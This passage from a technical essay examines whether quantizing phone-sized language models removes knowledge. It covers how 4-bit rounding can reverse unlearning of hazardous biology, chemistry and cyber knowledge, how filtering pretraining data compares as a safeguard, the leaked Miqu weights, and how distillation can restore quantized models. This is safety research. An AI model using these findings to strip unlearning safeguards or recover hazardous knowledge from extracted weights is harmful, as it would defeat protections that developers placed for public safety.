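| Original | 63.9 | 66.4 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 48.2 |
| Trained without the targeted articles | 33.1 | – | 36.0 | 55.0 | 46.5 |
| Gradient ascent, with training on other articles | 28.9 | 26.9 | 50.1 | 34.2 | 47.7 |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changed predictions on other articles | 27.1 | 29.0 | 50.9 | 23.1 | 45.8 |
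| Negative preference optimization, with training on other articles | 46.1 | 44.2 | 51.4 | 38.6 | 48.2 |

Rounding to 4 bits lowered the original model's score by almost 10 points but raised the first unlearned model's by 21, so their scores ended up close. GPTQ and AWQ gave much the same results as simple rounding, while 8-bit rounding changed the scores little.

The 83% figure appears to be relative to what the original model knew at 4-bit, not at full precision. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, retention rises to 89%, which matches the unlearned model's 4-bit score divided by the original's 4-bit score. The original had itself lost some of the knowledge at 4-bit, so the 4-bit unlearned models had less than 83% of what it knew at full precision.

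Rounding also raised the unlearned models' scores on the other articles. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) counts a rise after rounding as recovery of the targeted knowledge only if scores on comparable control questions don't rise by a similar amount. In the second gradient-ascent model, the targeted score rose by 24 points and the score on the other articles by 23. By that standard, rounding mostly undid the side effects of unlearning along with the unlearning itself, but the targeted knowledge returned either way, which is what matters for safety.

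Zhang and colleagues also tested facts about famous people, which a model learns in its original training, as it would hazardous knowledge. Unlearning by gradient ascent lowered the score on direct questions from 76.4 to 27.6, and rounding to 4 bits raised it to 49.3. They trained another version to reply that it didn't know the answer, and rounding raised its score from 25.7 to 47.3. Rounding can therefore weaken both unlearning and training to withhold answers.

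### Why small changes vanish

Unlearning methods that protect a model's other abilities change its weights very little. Rounding erases most of these changes, as it did the training step from 0.21 to 0.207 in the earlier example. Small changes are much more likely to survive 8-bit rounding than 4-bit rounding, because the steps of an 8-bit grid are one sixteenth as wide over the same range.

If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, the share that ends up at a different level is roughly

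$$\text{share changed} \approx \frac{|\Delta w|}{s}$$

where Δ*w* is the change in the weight and *s* is the distance between levels. A change of 0.003 on a grid with steps of 0.2 alters the stored value of about 1.5% of the weights. Sadhu and colleagues measured changes 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest step of a common 4-bit format, which by this estimate would alter at most about 2% of the weights, and often far fewer.

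Sadhu and colleagues conclude that small weight changes round to zero. *QUAIL* (2026) similarly puts the minimum change that survives at half a quantization step. But if a weight starts next to a rounding boundary, even a tiny change can push it across and move its stored value by a whole step. Rounding therefore erases most changes and magnifies a few, which may partly explain why the amount of knowledge that returns varies so much between experiments.

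### Later results on hazardous knowledge

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found a similar pattern on the news articles, where retained knowledge rose from about 13% to 54% after 4-bit rounding. The effect is usually much weaker on hazard tests.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues used RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text. RMU cut Llama-3-8B's average WMDP score from 58% to 29%, and rounding the weights to 4 bits afterward left the score at 27% with GPTQ and 29% with AWQ. But when the researchers applied 4-bit GPTQ before RMU and again after it, the model scored 45%. The same sequence with AWQ gave 27%.

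Sadhu and colleagues tested six existing unlearning methods on two models with 8 billion parameters, using the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions. In 15 of the 36 combinations, the score didn't rise after 4-bit rounding, and in another 17 it rose by less than 5 points. Some of the stable results come from models that unlearning had badly damaged. For example, after one method was applied, Llama-3.1-8B scored 25% on the biology questions both before and after rounding, but the method had also cut its MMLU score from 60% to 30%.

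The largest rise was in Qwen3-8B, whose cybersecurity score went from 27% to 40% after rounding. The original model, before unlearning, had scored 54%, so the margin above chance rose from 7% of its original level to 53%. The researchers didn't test the original model at 4 bits, so it is hard to tell how much of its knowledge would have survived rounding without unlearning.

Unlearning methods that make larger or more targeted changes seem to survive rounding better. Sadhu and colleagues' own method forces every weight it edits to move by at least one rounding step, and 4-bit rounding then lowered the hazard scores slightly. With *RepSelect* (2026), rounding raised the probability of the right answers to biology questions by at most 0.1 points. With the method in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), which was tested on other material, rounding left forgetting unchanged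 in one model, deepened it in a second and weakened it slightly in a third. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) tested its method on the news articles. Rounding raised the targeted score from 19 to 29, still below the 35 of a 4-bit model trained without the articles.

All of these experiments used PTQ, so they don't show what happens when a developer applies unlearning to a model and then compresses it with QAT. Billions of tokens of further training could preserve the unlearning or reteach the removed facts, depending on what the training text contains.

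Testing the full-precision model may therefore overstate the hazardous knowledge in the quantized version if rounding removes facts, or understate it if rounding reverses unlearning. Apple describes safety training in many languages, separate guardrail models and red teaming, in which people try to provoke unsafe answers. It doesn't state the precision of the models the red teams tested.

### Filtering the training data

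Developers can also keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant documents before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored near chance on the stricter biology test, which had the models rate each answer separately.

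The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, while several hundred steps or fewer can undo most earlier safeguards. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but quickly undid a safeguard added to another model after training. Quantization, like the Wikipedia training, changes the weights without targeting any particular knowledge. Rounding can undo unlearning because an unlearned model starts close to a version that knew the facts, whereas a filtered model has no such version.

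*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford, among others, in which undoing data filtering took orders of magnitude more computing power than undoing other safeguards. It also notes that researchers have not yet established how well filtering resists tampering in models trained on biological sequences.

Filtering requires a developer to decide before training what counts as hazardous, it can miss documents, and it doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than current ones of the same size, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50% on the biology questions.

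Filtering is still a much more reliable safeguard than quantization. A developer can choose what to filter and compare the result with an unfiltered model. Quantization removes general knowledge along with hazardous knowledge, and the developer can't choose what is lost. Developers also work to reduce the damage from quantization, so any protection it provides is likely to shrink as their methods improve.

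A developer can both filter the training data and quantize the model, because a filtered model still has to fit on a phone. The hazardous details that a filter misses probably appear in only a few documents, and rounding the weights is most likely to remove facts that rare.

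## Whether extracted weights can be restored to full precision

The safety argument's last premise is that someone who extracts the weights from a phone cannot undo the loss. Suppose that person already has the file. "Restoring" it could mean any of three things:

- writing the weights out in a 16-bit format
- recovering the values that the weights had before rounding
- regaining the behaviour that rounding damaged, such as the recall of a particular fact

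Extracted weights are easy to convert to a full-precision format, but the original values cannot be recovered from the file alone. Outside information can help approximate them more closely. The model's original behaviour can often be partly restored, and behaviour matters most for safety because someone seeking a fact can get it without the original weights.

### Writing the weights in 16 bits

A phone already dequantizes the weights whenever it runs the model. Saving the dequantized weights produces a file up to eight times larger. A 2-bit model with 3 billion parameters, for example, grows from 0.75 GB to 6 GB. But wherever the scale is 0.2, as in the opening example, its weights still take only the values −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. Apart from tiny differences in arithmetic, the larger model computes the same answers as the 2-bit model, including the wrong ones.

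In one real case, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, on or about January 28, 2024. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a quantized version of an old Mistral model. The file list in miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* contains three quantized versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB, and no 16-bit version. The model has 69 billion parameters, so the files average about 3.0, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight.

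Another user converted the largest file from a 5-bit format to a 16-bit one, which would take up about 138 GB. The model card on Hugging Face describes the result as "dequantised from q5 to f16". Given the same prompt, the two versions began with the same words and then diverged, as can happen when a small arithmetic difference changes one word and everything after it. The conversion restored none of the information lost in quantization, although a researcher quoted by VentureBeat called it a "good unquantized version".

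The conversion was still useful, because common tools for training and combining models work with 16-bit weights. The converted model scored 75.5% on MMLU, and its page now lists 25 fine-tuned versions and 50 merges, which combine its weights with those of other models. A leaked low-bit file can therefore be the basis for many other models. The case is weaker evidence about phone models, because 5-bit models usually perform about as well as their originals and there was little damage to repair.

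### Recovering the original values

In the opening example, rounding turns every weight above 0.2 into 0.3. *QUAIL* notes, in explaining why unlearning fails, that any grid gives all the weights in one interval the same quantized value. The original weight's position in the interval therefore can't be determined from the stored 0.3 alone.

Rounding a 3-billion-parameter model's weights from 16 bits to 2 discards 14 bits per weight, or 5.25 GB in total. Most of that data probably never held facts. By the earlier estimates, a model of this size, filled to capacity, holds about 6 billion bits of facts at full precision and 1.4 to 3.1 billion at 2 bits. The lost facts would then be 0.36 to 0.58 GB, or roughly 7 to 11% of the discarded data. Much of the rest was fine detail that made little difference to the model's predictions.

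A theorem called the data-processing inequality rules out getting the discarded bits back by calculation:

$$I(W;\, g(F)) \le I(W;\, F)$$

Here *W* is the original weights, *F* is the file, and *I* is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one thing from another. The function *g* is any calculation that uses only the file. No such calculation can extract more information about the original weights than the file contains, however fast the computer or clever the program.

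The file does allow an estimate of the original weights, and information theory limits how good it can be. Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond 4 Bits*, a Microsoft study of 2-bit models, measured the squared error in the weights as a share of their total squared size. Ordinary 2-bit rounding in groups of 128 left an error of 25 to 28%. The best possible choice of four levels left about 12%, and a codebook that rounds eight weights together left 8%. If the weights are independent and follow a bell curve, no method that uses *b* bits per weight can do better than

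$$\frac{\text{squared error}}{\text{squared size of the weights}} = 2^{-2b}$$

At 2 bits, this floor on the squared error is 6.25%, which means a typical error of a quarter of a typical weight's size. Ordinary rounding raises the typical error to about half. At 4 bits, the floor is only 0.4% and the typical error there is about 6%, so there is far less lost precision to recover.

A large error in the weights need not destroy a fact, though, as the signal-to-noise example showed.

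### What outside information could add

The inequality applies only to someone who has nothing but the file. If *Z* is outside information about the original model, the limit becomes

$$I(W;\, g(F,Z)) \le I(W;\, F) + I(W;\, Z \mid F)$$

The last term is the information about the weights that *Z* contains and the file does not. It could be large if the developer has published a close relative of the phone model at full precision. Google has done this for Gemini Nano 4. As McCullough notes, its base model, Gemma 4, has an open licence.

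The less the developer changed the weights after the two models diverged, the more closely a related public model's weights match the originals. Suppose a public model has a weight of 0.210 and further training changed it to 0.213 before rounding. The public value is then off by 0.003, whereas the average rounding error in the opening example was 0.05. Google's April posts don't describe the extra training that separates Nano 4 from Gemma 4, so the actual difference between their weights is unknown.

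For most purposes, though, nobody would need to reconstruct Nano 4. The related public model is available at full precision and probably contains most of the same facts, so reconstruction would add only what Google trained into Nano 4 separately. Quantization does little to protect a model's knowledge when a related model is public at full precision.

Apple says that it built its 2026 models in collaboration with Google and that they all "shared a common initial foundation" before Apple specialized them. It doesn't link that foundation to any openly released model.

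Several quantized versions of one model could also reveal more about the original weights than any single version. If one version places a weight above 0.2 and another, with a shifted grid, places it between 0.05 and 0.25, the original must lie between 0.2 and 0.25. A second version with the same grid adds no information. In the Mistral leak, the 5-bit file held most of the available information, and the smaller files could only have narrowed its intervals slightly.

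Narrowing the range of possible values for each weight may not bring back many facts. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* reports that rounding activations made the tested models miss 139 to 164 questions they had answered correctly, and correctly answer only 44 to 58 they had missed. The questions lost under different settings of the same model overlapped. If rounding weights has the same effect as rounding activations, facts missing from one version will often be missing from the others too.

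Successive releases of a phone's language model are also of limited use for restoring precision. Apple requires developers to train a new adapter for each version of its base model, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models*, which suggests that the weights change between versions. If so, two releases are different models, each rounded once, rather than two roundings of the same model.

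Developers leave some parts of a model, such as Apple's embedding table, at higher precision. These parts are closer to their original values, but they are little help in recovering the individual 2-bit weights elsewhere. They also do little to compensate for the precision lost in those weights, as Chang and colleagues found when they restored some layers to full precision.

An adapter can reveal more if the developer stores part of the original model's weights in it. Before compressing its 2025 server model, Apple moved the most significant components of the weight matrices into the adapter and compressed only the remainder. Apple describes this step only for the server model. It trains the phone model's adapters to correct compression errors instead.

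### The missing original of a QAT model

After post-training quantization (PTQ), it is clear what full restoration would mean: recovering the 16-bit weights would recover the lost quality as well.

Quantization-aware training (QAT) complicates restoration because the original could be either the finished full-precision model the developer started from or the master copy the developer adjusts during QAT.

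The phone file is a rounded version of the master copy, so each code narrows the corresponding master weight to a range of values. But recovering the master copy might not improve the model, because the training loss was calculated using only the rounded weights. Master weights of 0.21 and 0.35, for example, both rounded to 0.3 and therefore gave the same loss. Running the master copy without rounding would give the other layers inputs they had never been trained on, and could make the answers worse.

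The starting model probably recalls more facts, but after QAT the phone file is no longer a rounded copy of it. Sukthanker and colleagues explain that PTQ keeps each layer close to its full-precision counterpart, while QAT lets weights and internal signals drift away if this improves the final predictions. Suppose a weight was 0.21 in the starting model and QAT moved it to 0.12. The phone stores 0.1, and the range of values that round to 0.1 does not include 0.21.

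For a 2-bit QAT model like Apple's, the better, full-precision original exists only on the developer's servers, and its weights can't be estimated well from the file on the phone. QAT moved the weights less at 3 and 4 bits in Meta's *ParetoQ* experiments, so the phone model stays closer to the original at those bit widths.

### Regaining lost behaviour

An outsider can improve a low-bit model without recovering any of its original weights, by training the model itself or a small adapter added to it. The most effective published repairs use distillation, in which a "student" model is trained to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. For a quantized student, the teacher is usually its full-precision original.

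In *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026), Das, Patwari and colleagues at the chipmaker AMD tested this on Qwen3-4B, which is about the size of model that phones run. They rounded nearly half of the model's weights to 2 bits, covering two of the three large matrices in each feed-forward block, and kept the rest at 16 bits. They then trained adapters on 10,000 passages that the original model had written. Sukthanker and colleagues started from a stronger 2-bit method, which stores pointers into a table of values, and retrained only the table. Their scores are averages over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA.

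The table's Qwen3-4B rows come from the AMD study and the others from the Microsoft study. The last column gives the share of lost points that training regained.

| Model | Test | Full precision | Quantized | After recovery | Loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 68.3 | 24.5 | 60.5 | 82% |
| Qwen3-4B | BoolQ (yes-no questions about a passage) | 84.9 | 38.4 | 82.5 | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 59.3 | 3.4 | 53.4 | 89% |
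| Qwen3-4B | TinyGSM8k (school mathematics) | 56.3 | 1.5 | 27.8 | 48% |
| Phi-4-mini | Seven-test average | 71.0 | 63.0 | 64.1 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Seven-test average | 73.1 | 65.7 | 67.4 | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Seven-test average | 72.6 | 66.0 | 67.8 | 27% |

Qwen3-4B gained much more because simple rounding had reduced its MMLU score to no better than guessing, while the models in the Microsoft study had already avoided most of that damage. The final results were similar, with Qwen3-4B at 89% of its original MMLU score and the other three models at 90 to 93% of their original averages. Short training seems to bring a badly rounded model up to roughly the level of one that was rounded well, and then stop helping. The comparison is loose because the tests differ and half of Qwen3-4B was never rounded.

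*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* gives a similar result for a model that shipped. The 2025 on-device model scored 67.8% on MMLU at 16 bits and 64.4% at 2 bits, after QAT and recovery adapters, so it kept 92% of its margin above guessing. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 85.1% to 82.3%. Apple reports no score for the 2-bit weights without adapters, so the adapters' share of the recovery is unknown. The MMLU figures also conflict with the 1.5% improvement that Apple reported elsewhere for the same model, and the technical report doesn't explain the difference. The drop in MMLU is more in line with other 2-bit results.

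In the AMD study, Qwen3-4B regained 82% of its loss on MMLU but about half of its loss on school mathematics, which suggests that knowledge is not the hardest thing to restore. Das and colleagues suggest that mathematics may need training data of its own. In the Microsoft study, a version of Phi-4-mini calibrated on reasoning text improved in mathematics, from 54.1% to 62.5%, and in programming, from 20.7% to 36.6%. Its average on the seven tests rose by 2.5 points, but its score for following instructions fell by 4.5 points.

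These results say little about long-tail facts, however, because neither study asked for obscure facts without answer options, before and after recovery.

### The need for a teacher

Distillation doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the teacher supplies outside information. In the AMD study, the original model generated the training passages and provided the probabilities for every token in them. A second set of adapters learned from an existing question-and-answer dataset instead, with much the same results (61.2% on MMLU), but the original model was still the teacher.

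Someone with only the phone file lacks that teacher, but a less compressed copy of the same model would do. Sukthanker and colleagues found that a 4-bit teacher worked as well as a 16-bit one (63.6% against 63.5%). Memory is unlikely to be an obstacle, since they estimate that repairing Phi-4-mini takes about 9 GB for the models and training state, which fits on a single data-centre chip. The repair would be easy for Gemma 4 but unnecessary, because its full-precision weights are public. If a phone model has no published relative, an outsider could distil from a different model, but this would teach the phone model the other model's knowledge rather than restore its own.

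Repairs made while the model is running can depend just as heavily on the original, full-precision model. Alimaskina and colleagues raised a 2-bit Qwen3-32B's score on competition mathematics from 65.0% to 87.2% with plans and loop checks that both used the full-precision model.

Without a teacher, the published gains are small. Hoang and colleagues trained adapters for 3-bit models on about 41 million tokens of general text. The average score on nine tests rose from 57.6% to 58.1% in Llama-7B and from 51.5% to 52.2% in OPT-6.7B. Those models had lost less to begin with, and the training was short, so more training might achieve more. QAT can produce larger gains, but it takes billions of tokens.

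A phone model may also have less left to regain than the models in these studies. Apple has already applied QAT and recovery adapters, so an outsider who tried the same would start with the easiest improvements already made and would have worse data than Apple.

### Unmasked facts and newly taught ones

When further training lets a quantized model correctly answer a question it had been getting wrong, the training either restored access to a fact still in the weights or taught the fact again. Suppose the model can no longer name Dante's birthplace. If the training text includes "Dante was born in Florence", a later right answer shows only that the model can learn the fact. If the model answers correctly after training on text that never mentions Dante, the weights probably still encoded his birthplace.

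A person who fine-tunes a phone model on specialist documents already has those documents, so the main gain is convenience. Therefore, only unmasked facts and facts supplied by a teacher model count as knowledge that quantization had appeared to remove.

The AMD result looks mostly like unmasking, meaning that the damaged layers had prevented the model from using knowledge it still had. Its MMLU score rose by 36 points, although ten thousand passages could hardly have stated the answers to most of the test's questions, which span dozens of subjects. Das and colleagues likewise attribute the recovery to the adapters bringing the model's outputs back into line with the original's, since scores also rose on types of test unlike anything in the training text. Two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence about phones. More than half of the weights had never been rounded, so many facts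 may never have been affected, and the training used a teacher's probabilities, which carry far more information than the text alone.

The retraining method in the Microsoft study left less room for new facts because it changed the table of values while keeping the pointers, which make up most of the file, fixed. The gains probably came from better use of what the pointers already encoded. They were small, which fits the view that much of the remaining loss at 2 bits is real.

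Other recovery results clearly include newly taught skills. In *Self-Distillation as a Performance Recovery Mechanism for LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) at PayPal quantized Gemma-4-12B to 4 bits, which lowered its score on a tool-use test from 51.6% to 40.2% and its MMLU score from 77.6% to 74.9%. Distillation on the target tasks then raised the task scores above those of the full-precision original. Recovery alone would not be expected to exceed the original, so part of the gain must be new skill. The team also found that the repaired model's internal signals moved closer to the original's, and that recovery weakened when they penalized this movement. The paper is an unfinished draft, with a to-do note still in its description of the experiments, so its figures deserve some caution.

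Fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that the developer suppressed by unlearning. That knowledge was in the weights both before and after quantization, so its return is not evidence of what quantization removes.

### The held-out-facts test

One experiment can distinguish whether further training restores a quantized model's access to facts still in its weights or teaches it those facts again. Researchers collect harmless facts that the full-precision model recalls but the quantized one does not, and randomly split them in half. They train the quantized model on one half and test it on the other. The training text contains none of the held-out answers, so any that the model now recalls must already have been in its weights.

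Deeb and Roger (2024) developed this test for unlearning in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Under their strict definition, a fact has been removed only if the mutual information between the model's weights and the answer is zero. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights of a model that had lost this fact would not differ in any predictable way.

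The definition also applies to rounding. Suppose two full-precision models differ only because one learned 1948 and the other 1949. If rounding gives both models the same codes, the fact is lost, and training on other facts can't restore it. If some of the codes differ, the file still contains some information about the answer, though perhaps too little for the model to use.

The test works only if the facts are independent, meaning that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the rest. Years of unrelated events are suitable, but the capitals and currencies of the same countries might not be. Deeb and Roger's sets included the years of twentieth-century events and exam questions grouped into subjects with little overlap. They trained on four fifths of each set, or 628 questions, and tested on the remaining 157. They also made a set of invented people with random birth years, which were certain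 to be independent.

They scored each unlearning method by its recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after training}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

Giving the original model the same training matters, because practice with a question format can raise any model's score. For facts learned in the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method that had left the model's other abilities largely intact, so these methods had hidden most of the facts without removing them.

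No published study appears to have run this test on a quantized model. Hoang and colleagues came closest when they compared trained prompts with adapters. On five tests of world knowledge, their best prompts raised the 3-bit Llama-7B's average from 50.6% to 52.2%, while the best adapters reached only 50.8%. On language tests, the adapters did slightly better. The pattern suggests some unmasking, but the researchers trained on general web text or Wikipedia articles and didn't check whether these contained the answers, so they had no facts known to be held out.

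The test would also need some changes for a quantized model. If researchers choose facts because the model failed on them once, some will be near misses that any further training might recover, so they would need a second quantized copy, trained for as long on unrelated text. Suppose the copy trained on related facts answers 300 of 500 held-out questions correctly and the second copy answers 50. Training on related facts then accounts for 250 recovered answers, or half of the held-out set. Researchers could not use the full-precision original as the teacher, because its probabilities might leak the answers. The questions should not include answer options, because the test would then measure recognition again.

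A successful recovery would be easier to interpret than a failed one. Deeb and Roger expect training on some facts to help recover the others because unlearning suppressed them all in the same way. Rounding may not affect all facts in the same way. If rounding errors build up across layers and disturb all recall, training on half of the facts could correct the disturbance and bring back the other half. If rounding has weakened each fact separately, the held-out facts could stay lost even though traces of them remain in the file, so a failed recovery would show only that this kind of training doesn't restore them.

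The fairest test would use facts the model learned in its original training. Deeb and Roger found signs that unlearning looks more robust than it is when researchers first add the facts by fine-tuning, and tests of quantization might be misleading in the same way. Gemma 4 would be a suitable model because its 16-bit weights are public. Researchers could use those weights to find out which harmless facts the phone version has lost, then leave the weights out of the training meant to restore those facts.
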